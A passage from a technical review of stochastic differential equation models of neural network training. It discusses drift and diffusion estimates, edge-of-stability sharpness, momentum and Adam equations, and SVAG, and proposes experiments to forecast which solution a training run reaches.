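A correlation of 0.98 is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the weights change little within an epoch, the previous density would give almost the same result without any equation. Restarting from the measured density also prevents errors from accumulating, whereas a forecast of the endpoint has to cover all of training without correction. The other middle layer has only two rows, too few to define a density. Bu and colleagues find that the drift accounts for nearly all of the change in the density and that the diffusion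 only blurs the result. That is consistent with how the rows of one matrix move together in a single run, but it does not measure the spread between separate runs, which determines the probability of each outcome.

### Equations fitted to recorded paths

*Learning Gradient Flow* (Norman, Maute and colleagues, 2026), an engineering study, comes closest to estimating coefficients from recordings. It aims to reduce the computation needed for gradients, which in engineering design can require a large physical simulation at every step. The method runs an ordinary optimiser for some steps, fits a drift to the recorded path by least squares with a library of polynomials, and then follows the fitted drift instead of the real gradient. After a set number of steps, it returns to the real optimiser, records a new stretch and fits again.

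For problems with many variables, the method first projects the path onto the few directions in which it varies most. Even then, the library of candidate terms grows quickly. With five variables, a quadratic drift has 21 terms for each variable and a linear drift has six, while ten recorded steps provide only ten equations for each variable. The method therefore uses simple polynomials and refits them often.

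Norman and colleagues handle Adam in a way that is useful for training in general. They include its running averages of past gradients as variables, use the known equations for these averages, and fit only the gradient, so the fitted model has no hidden memory from the optimiser.

In reported tests on five problems, including finding unknown material properties and designing the shape of a structure, the method often sped up optimisation considerably. It works as long as the recorded stretch of the optimisation resembles what comes next. The fitted drift gives no sign when this stops being true, because the method no longer computes the loss.

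The method has no diffusion term, so it predicts a single path and gives no probabilities for different outcomes. At best, it approximates noise-free continuation with less computation. A drift fitted to steps in one valley also contains no information about the other side of the hill. Batch noise makes the fitting much harder. In the earlier worked example with η = 0.1 and 2D = 0.1, estimating the drift from ten steps of one run gives a standard error of √(0.1/1) = 0.32, which is larger than the drift of about 0.2 at a typical distance from the bottom. Norman and colleagues expect that fitting methods designed for noisy data would help in that case. Such methods can reduce the errors from differentiating a noisy path, but the random motion of the weights is part of training, and only more data averages it out.

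### A test within reach

The complete test needs only existing techniques and little compute. Ignashin and colleagues have already trained a 386-parameter digit classifier 1,000 times from the same starting point, about as many runs as the test needs.

1. Choose a checkpoint early enough that copies trained with fresh batches still reach different solutions.
2. Train 1,200 copies to the end. Group the endpoints by noise-free continuation and shared test errors, as Yang and colleagues do.
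3. Set 200 copies aside. Use the other 1,000 to choose one or two directions in weight space and to estimate drift and diffusion in successive time windows.
4. At several times during training, forecast the outcome of each of the 200 copies from its current position, and compute the Brier scores of the equation, noise-free continuation and past frequencies.
5. Train another set of copies at a different η/B, forecast their outcomes without fitting again, and compare the result with the rule based on η/B.

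Step 2 could end the test early. If the endpoints fall into dozens of small groups, one or two variables won't be enough to distinguish them, and if they all fall into one group, there is nothing to forecast. Choosing a later checkpoint reduces the number of groups, but the forecast then covers less of training. With 200 held-out runs, the test could detect the advantage of a good equation in the 70% and 90% rows of the table. Step 5 is the hardest for a fitted equation, because stronger noise moves runs into regions the original 1,000 copies rarely visited.

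## Large models, changing learning rates and a single run

The complete test is feasible for a small digit classifier because it can be trained a thousand times with plain SGD at a fixed learning rate. A large language model is usually trained once, with a variant of the Adam optimiser, a learning rate that rises and then falls, and sometimes a changing mix of data. Each of these differences breaks an assumption behind the Fokker-Planck equation or its estimates. Most can be addressed by recording more variables or doing more runs, and the hardest to address is having only one run.

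### Training near the stability threshold

The Langevin equation assumes short steps, so the learning rate η times the sharpness should be well below 1. Training tends to break this condition. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that under full-batch descent the sharpness rises to the threshold 2/η and stays close to it, while the loss keeps falling. At that threshold, each step moves the weights across the valley floor to the same distance on the other side.

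With small batches, the sharpness levels off lower. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain this as a balance between two effects. Descent tends to lead into regions of higher curvature, which raises the sharpness at a rate a. Swings across the valley push the run back towards lower curvature at a rate rx²/2, where x is the distance from the valley floor and r is the strength of the push. The two effects cancel when the mean of x² is 2a/r. Near the threshold, one step multiplies x by −(1 + ηy), where y is the sharpness minus 2/η, and adds noise of variance η²σ². The mean of x² can then stay constant only if

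[1 − (1 + ηy)²] × 2a/r = η²σ²

For small ηy, this gives

y = −ηrσ²/(4a)

Since σ² shrinks as 1/B, the gap between the sharpness and 2/η should also shrink as 1/B. Liao and colleagues tested this on a small network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 2/η equal to 200. The sharpness settled at 207.8 with full batches, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. A convolutional network settled at 202 with full batches and 131 with batches of 50. In the first network, the gap shrank as B^(−1.27), slightly faster than predicted. The experiment tests the scaling better than the size of the gap, because the predicted size is sensitive to how one measures a.

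Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found no single power law across their networks. The final sharpness depended on the whole path of training, so η and B alone do not determine it. A quantity they call batch sharpness did settle at 2/η, regardless of batch size. It is the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient. When they raised the learning rate or cut the batch size partway through training, the loss surged, even though ordinary sharpness was below both the old threshold and the new one.

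They call these surges catapults. Catapults also happen without a change of settings, when a run draws several unusually sharp batches in a row. This makes forecasting harder, because drift and diffusion describe gradual movement, while a catapult moves the run a long way in a few steps. Andreyev and Beneventano did not test whether runs land in a different basin after a catapult.

They also conclude that standard continuous equations cannot describe where SGD settles. They base this on a comparison of SGD with batches of 16 and full-batch descent with three kinds of artificial noise. Neither Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions nor Gaussian noise that matched only the variance of each parameter kept the sharpness well below 2/η. The sharpness did stay well below 2/η when every example had a random Gaussian weight in the gradient.

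The third result narrows the conclusion, because Gaussian weights on the examples also produce Gaussian gradient noise, and with suitably chosen weights its covariance is Σ at every point. A Gaussian model may therefore work if Σ changes with position as it does in SGD. The step size remains a problem, because no diffusion matches SGD in a direction where ηλ is between 1 and 2. Ignashin and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their Gaussian substitutes for SGD take steps of size η, so their comparisons test the shape of the noise but not the move to continuous time.

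Forecasters can keep the drift and diffusion estimates and simulate them one SGD step at a time, or record only every second step. They can also record only the flatter directions, though the size of the swings in sharp directions still affects the drift in other directions. Andreyev and Beneventano ran all their experiments on image tasks, without momentum or Adam.

### Momentum

With momentum, the optimiser keeps a velocity v, which it multiplies by a factor β at each step before subtracting the new gradient. The weights then move by ηv. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, derive a second-order Langevin equation for this process. Without weight decay it is

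(η/2)(1 + β) θ″ + (1 − β) θ′ = −∇L + √(ηΣ) ξ(t)

where ξ is white noise and the primes are time derivatives. It describes a particle with mass η(1 + β)/2 and friction 1 − β. The state consists of the position and the velocity, so the Fokker-Planck equation needs twice as many variables.

The velocity's dependence on its past values decays over a time equal to the mass divided by the friction. For β = 0.9 this is 9.5η, or 9.5 steps. If the recorded variable hardly changes in ten steps, we can leave the velocity out, and the ratio A/D is then the same as for plain SGD with a learning rate of η/(1 − β). The run oscillates like a lightly damped spring in directions where the curvature is above (1 − β)²/(2η(1 + β)), which is only 0.026 for η = 0.1 and β = 0.9. A forecast in such a direction has to include the velocity, which the optimiser already stores.

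### Adam

Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, derived a set of equations for it. After the first stretch of training they are approximately

dθ = −(m/P) dt

dm = c₁(∇L − m) dt + c₁σ₀ √S dW

du = c₂(diag S − u) dt

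S is the gradient noise covariance for a single example, σ₀ is η/√B, and u is the running average of the squared gradient, rescaled by the noise level. P is σ₀√u plus a small constant, and c₁ and c₂ set how quickly old values fade from the two averages. Time is η² times the number of steps, whereas for SGD it is η times that number. The state has three numbers per weight.

These equations assume that the noise in a single gradient is much larger than the gradient itself. Malladi and colleagues show that no such equation exists in the opposite case. Their theorem also leaves out the start of training, when Adam's bias correction changes quickly. The first-order equations in *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) have the same singularity at time zero. This gap matters for forecasting endpoints because the outcome is most sensitive at the start.

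Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, argue that the 2022 equations are accurate mainly near minima, and derive new ones for Adam with weight decay and for a simpler relative, SignSGD. SignSGD moves every weight by exactly η, against the sign of its batch gradient. For a weight with gradient g and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the coefficients are

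A = −erf(g/(σ√2))

D = (η/2)(1 − A²)

where erf is the error function, which rises from −1 to 1. If g is a tenth of σ, the drift is −0.08 and the diffusion is almost exactly η/2. Doubling the noise halves the drift and leaves the diffusion where it was. In SGD, the same change would leave the drift alone and quadruple the diffusion.

The direction in which runs fall depends on A/D. For SGD this ratio grows as B/η, but for SignSGD with strong noise it grows as √B/η, because σ shrinks as 1/√B. The simple rule that a fitted equation has to outperform should in this case use η/√B instead of η/B. Malladi and colleagues similarly find that when the batch size for Adam grows by a factor κ, the learning rate should grow by √κ, with matching changes to Adam's moving averages. Under this rule, the accuracy of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 differed by at most 3% between batch sizes of 256 and 8,192.

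With Adam, the movement along a recorded direction is the projection of m/P. The projection of m does not determine this movement, because P differs between weights, so the quantity to record is the projection of the full update.

### Testing the equation at a price one can pay

Simulating the Langevin equation directly takes far more compute than training does. Li, Malladi and Arora proposed a cheaper method in 2021, which they called SVAG. It uses the ordinary training code with a learning rate of η/ℓ and ℓ times as many steps. A smaller learning rate alone would weaken the diffusion, so SVAG amplifies the gradient noise to compensate. It draws two batches and combines their gradients with the weights

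½(1 + √(2ℓ − 1)) and ½(1 − √(2ℓ − 1))

The weights add up to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged. Their squares add up to ℓ, so the noise variance is ℓ times as large and the diffusion remains ηΣ/2. For ℓ = 4 the weights are 1.82 and −0.82. As ℓ grows, the process approaches the Langevin equation. If a moderate ℓ gives the same results as ordinary training, the Langevin equation describes ordinary training well.

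In the toy model with random batch curvature, with η = 0.5, λ = 1, d = 1 and Γ = 2, the long-run variance is 1.0 for SGD and 0.5 for the Langevin equation. SVAG with ℓ = 4 gives 0.57, which is close to the Langevin value and far from the SGD value, so it detects the gap between the two. SVAG takes 2ℓ times as much compute as a normal run, or eight times as much here.

Malladi and colleagues extended SVAG to Adam, replacing each original step with ℓ² small ones. They compared values of ℓ up to 8 with ordinary training on the image classifier ResNet-50, and the gradient norm, total gradient noise and accuracies followed nearly the same curves. They ran similar comparisons on other vision and language models. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues integrated their own equations numerically for four kinds of network, including a small transformer, and the resulting loss curves followed those of the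 optimisers.

Matching loss curves is much weaker evidence than matching endpoints. Suppose a loss has two mirror-image valleys and half of the real runs end in each. An equation that sent 90% of runs to one valley would still reproduce the loss, accuracy and gradient norm exactly. In principle the theorems cover endpoints, since they apply to any sufficiently smooth function of the weights, including one that is 1 in one valley and 0 in the other. But they don't give the learning rate below which the approximation is accurate for a given network.

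| Comparison with real training | Largest network | Quantity compared |
|---|---|---|
| Malladi and colleagues, 2022 | Large vision and language models | Accuracy, gradient norm, total noise |
| Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues, 2024 | Residual network and small transformer | Training loss |
| Ignashin and colleagues, 2026 | Language model, 6.6 million parameters | Spread around one solution |
| Schmid and Murray, 2026 | Digit classifier, 4,753 parameters | Mean and total spread over 200 steps |

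None of these compares the share of runs that reach each solution. SVAG could make this comparison without estimating drift or diffusion. One would train 100 ordinary runs and 100 SVAG runs with ℓ = 4 from the same checkpoint, and count how many of each reach each solution. For SGD this takes as much computation as 900 ordinary runs, and it would detect a difference of about 15 percentage points in the shares.

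### The dispute over heavy tails

If single-example gradients have finite variance, their average over a large enough batch is close to Gaussian. Simsekli, Sagun and Gurbuzbalaban reported in 2019 that the variance may be infinite. Batch gradients would then have a heavy-tailed distribution, and a rare, very large step could carry a run over a barrier. Other researchers have linked heavy tails to the poor performance of SGD on language models. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kunstner and others that traces much of the effect to some words being far more common than others.

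Critics dispute the measurements. According to Malladi and colleagues, the 2019 method for estimating the tail is meant for single numbers and can classify an ordinary Gaussian as heavy-tailed when applied to vectors. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* proves that the variance of the noise is finite under mild conditions on the data. It also finds that, in two image classifiers, more individual weights pass a test for Gaussian noise as the batch grows. The share that pass is somewhat inflated, because weights whose noise is always zero also pass.

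Over a finite training set, the variance of the gradient noise at fixed weights is always finite, although much of the argument is about whether it is infinite. A forecast depends more on whether the noise is close to Gaussian at the batch size and lag in use. Kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance, is 3 for a Gaussian, and averaging over B independent examples divides its excess over 3 by B. If single-example gradients have a kurtosis of 100, the average over a batch of 100 has a kurtosis of 3.97, and the sum of ten such steps has 3.10. If the single-example kurtosis is 10,000, the same sum has a kurtosis of about 13, and a model with only drift and diffusion would understate the large jumps.

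Some published models now combine both views. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues, 2026) uses a heavy-tailed distribution for single-example gradients and a Gaussian for batch averages. Malladi and colleagues consider the question open for real networks. Their simulations reproduced Adam's test accuracy, so heavy tails are probably not essential for accuracy, but rare crossings between valleys could still depend on them.

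A forecast needs the noise only along one or two recorded directions. Each change there is a single number, so the objection about vectors does not apply, and the earlier fourth-moment check answers the question for the recorded variable. Adam makes heavy tails less harmful because it divides by the typical gradient size. SignSGD moves each weight by at most η per step, however large the gradient is. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues show that noise with infinite variance affects SignSGD only slightly but makes SGD diverge.

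Shuffled batches also cause fewer problems in very large runs, because their errors become correlated only when training returns to data it has already used. *Towards Continuous-Time Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement* (2025) points out that, during the first pass over independently drawn data, shuffling is the same as drawing a fresh example each time. A language model that reads most of its text once therefore fits the assumption of independent noise better than a digit classifier trained for 100 epochs.

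### Slow spreading late in training

In ordinary diffusion, the mean squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to time. Kunin and colleagues took five image classifiers that had already converged on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained them for ten more epochs. The squared distance the weights moved grew as k^c, where k is the number of steps and c differed from 1, a pattern physicists call anomalous diffusion. Changing the learning rate, batch size or momentum could move c from below 1 to above 1 or back, and a larger learning rate made the weights spread more slowly.

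Kunin and colleagues explain the exponent with their existing second-order Langevin equation, in which the velocity at one step is correlated with later velocities. After they fitted one constant, their formula also predicted how the size of a step depends on η, β and the batch size in ResNet-18.

A wide range of curvatures can also produce a power law, even without momentum. Suppose the number of directions with curvature above λ is proportional to 1/√λ, and the noise is proportional to the curvature. After n steps, the directions with curvature above roughly 1/(2ηn) have stopped spreading. Their number grows as √n and each contributes the same amount to the squared distance, so the total also grows as √n, although every direction follows an ordinary Langevin equation with constant coefficients.

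Kunin and colleagues projected one ResNet-18 run onto the first and thirtieth Hessian eigenvectors, whose curvatures differ by a factor of about six. The run covered both directions about equally, though this is a judgement from a plot of one run. This is better evidence for equal spread than the language model of Ignashin and colleagues provides, because the curvatures measured there were all close together.

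Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, propose a more radical change. They replace the time derivative in the Fokker-Planck equation with a fractional derivative of order α, between 0 and 1:

𝒟ᵅp = ∇·(D∇p + γp∇L)

Here γ is a constant. The fractional derivative is a weighted average of the past rates of change of p, with weights that fall off as a power of the elapsed time, so the density's evolution depends on its whole history. The paper prints a minus sign before the last term, but that would push runs toward higher loss and contradict the paper's own stationary density. The paper compares training to diffusion through a porous material, in which low-loss regions are the pores.

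The theory was tested mainly on small networks that classify handwritten digits, using 50 copies of one network and 18 architectures. The weights' distance from their starting point grew more slowly than in ordinary diffusion. The theory relates the exponent of this growth to the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume of good weights around a solution shrinks as the allowed loss decreases. It also predicts that the spectral dimension is never larger than this coefficient, and this held for every network tested.

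That test is weaker than it looks. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculate the spectral dimension by multiplying the measured exponent of the distance by twice the learning coefficient. The inequality is therefore equivalent to the exponent being at most ½, meaning that the weights spread no faster than in ordinary diffusion. The momentum and curvature explanations also predict slow spreading.

Even if the fractional equation is right, it may not change which solution a run reaches. If α is constant and the coefficients do not depend on time, the equation describes runs that follow the same paths as ordinary diffusion but pause along the way, sometimes for a very long time. The pauses delay arrival at a valley but do not affect which valley a run reaches first. They would matter if training stopped before the runs had arrived.

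### Learning-rate schedules and changing data

Large runs use a learning rate schedule, so the diffusion η(t)Σ/2 depends on time even where Σ does not. If the data also change during training, so do the loss and the drift. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) shows that the two schedules interact strongly. The researchers trained a language model with 630 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on 21 billion more tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematics. They varied when the mathematics appeared.

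When the learning rate fell throughout the second stage, mixing the mathematics with web text over a longer period gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it for the end. At a constant learning rate, saving it for the end gave the lower loss. The same reversal appeared in a model with 2.99 billion parameters. In all 19 sweeps over the timing of the decay, the best choice was to keep the learning rate high after the mathematics was introduced and lower it only in the last 10% to 40% of the remaining steps.

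Suppose that 10% of the tokens are mathematics and that the learning rate falls linearly to zero. Placing all the mathematics in the last tenth of the steps gives it 0.5% of the cumulative learning rate that a constant schedule would provide over the whole run. Spreading it over the last half, as a fifth of every batch, gives it 2.5%, or five times as much. At a constant rate, both choices give it 10%, and the later one is better because training on mathematics can then remove noise left over from earlier steps.

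The study uses a Langevin equation with a quadratic loss for each kind of data to explain the reversal. The equation reproduces it, but a quadratic loss has only one valley, so the analysis doesn't cover which of several solutions a run reaches. The experiments don't measure this either, since they compare average losses rather than the share of runs that reach each endpoint.

Part of the time dependence is easy to handle because the schedule is known in advance. At fixed weights, the gradient on a mixture of web text and mathematics is the weighted average of the two separate gradients, so we can measure each once and compute the drift for any mixture. This does not work for a summary variable, because its drift is an average over the networks that training produces at a given value of the variable. A different schedule produces different networks, so estimates from one schedule may be wrong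 under another, even at points in training where the learning rate and data are the same.

### What one run can reveal

A single run passes through each state once. Suppose it spends 100 steps near some value of the recorded variable, with η = 0.1 and 2D = 0.1, and moves by 0.5. Over those steps, chance alone produces movements with a standard deviation of 1. The drift estimate is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.1, so the movement could have come from a drift in either direction or from no drift. The same 100 steps give the diffusion with a relative standard error of about 14%.

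Averaging over neighbouring values helps only if the drift is nearly the same at those values. To forecast the odds of entering each valley from a hilltop, we also need the drift on both sides, but a finished run provides information only about the side it went down.

One option is to train many smaller copies of a large model. A network that needs a hundredth of the compute can be trained 1,000 times with the compute of ten large runs. But changing the size changes the problem, because both the barriers between solutions and the sensitivity of the outcome depend on width. Scaling rules such as the one for Adam keep the continuous equation the same when the batch size changes, but they do not cover a change of width. A cautious experiment would estimate the coefficients at several sizes, extrapolate, and check the forecast at a size not used in the fit.

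**Pooling similar weights.** One could treat the thousands of neurons in each layer of a large network as samples of the same process, as Bu and colleagues did with the rows of a matrix. But all the neurons in a run see the same batches. If a batch happens to push every neuron in the same direction, the pooled estimate includes that push in the drift, although the next run might draw a batch that pushes them the opposite way.

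Branching from a checkpoint, which means training copies of it on different batches, separates drift from chance. Kunin and colleagues did something close to this when they resumed converged networks under different settings, but those networks had probably already settled in one valley of the loss. The table gives rough estimates of the compute needed for a run of 100,000 steps, as multiples of the compute for the run itself.

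| Experiment | Cost in full runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 copies from 1% of training to the end | 49.5 | Share at each endpoint, within 7 points |
| 50 copies from halfway to the end | 25 | The same, for a later checkpoint |
| 50 copies for 1,000 steps from each of ten checkpoints | 5 | Drift and diffusion near ten points of the path |
| 10,000 batch gradients at each of ten checkpoints, with the weights frozen | 1 | Drift and noise for ten particular networks |

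If the original run cost $50 million, even the third experiment would cost $250 million. It provides 50,000 steps at each checkpoint. With 2D = 0.1, the standard error of the drift is 0.0045 if the copies stay near one value, and 0.014 per bin if they spread evenly over ten bins. Running the branches to the end of training costs five to ten times as much, but it shows the outcomes directly and needs no equation. Short branches save money only if the equation can be trusted to forecast the rest of training, which no copy has reached. If the copies leave the hilltop within their 1,000 steps, counting where they go is simpler than fitting an equation.

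Copies of one checkpoint also give the drift for only one network, and a single original run has no other networks at that stage of training. Branching very early and letting the copies diverge solves this, but then the compute needed approaches that of the first row.

**Gradients at frozen weights.** A single run passes through each state only once. The remedy that takes the least compute is to stop at a checkpoint and compute gradients with the weights held fixed for as long as the measurement takes. For a language model that reads its data once, the exact full gradient takes about as much compute as the whole training run, so in practice one averages over N batches. The variance of this average is Σ/N, which equals 2D/T, the variance of the drift estimate from N recorded training steps. A frozen gradient therefore gives as much information about the drift as a training step. The same gradients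 also give an estimate of the noise.

This method measures the drift only where the run has been. We can shift the weights along the recorded direction and compute gradients there, including on the far side of a hill, but the drift we measure can differ from the drift in the runs whose endpoints we want to forecast. In a real run the other weights would have adjusted along the way, most of them slowly, so training would not have produced the shifted network.
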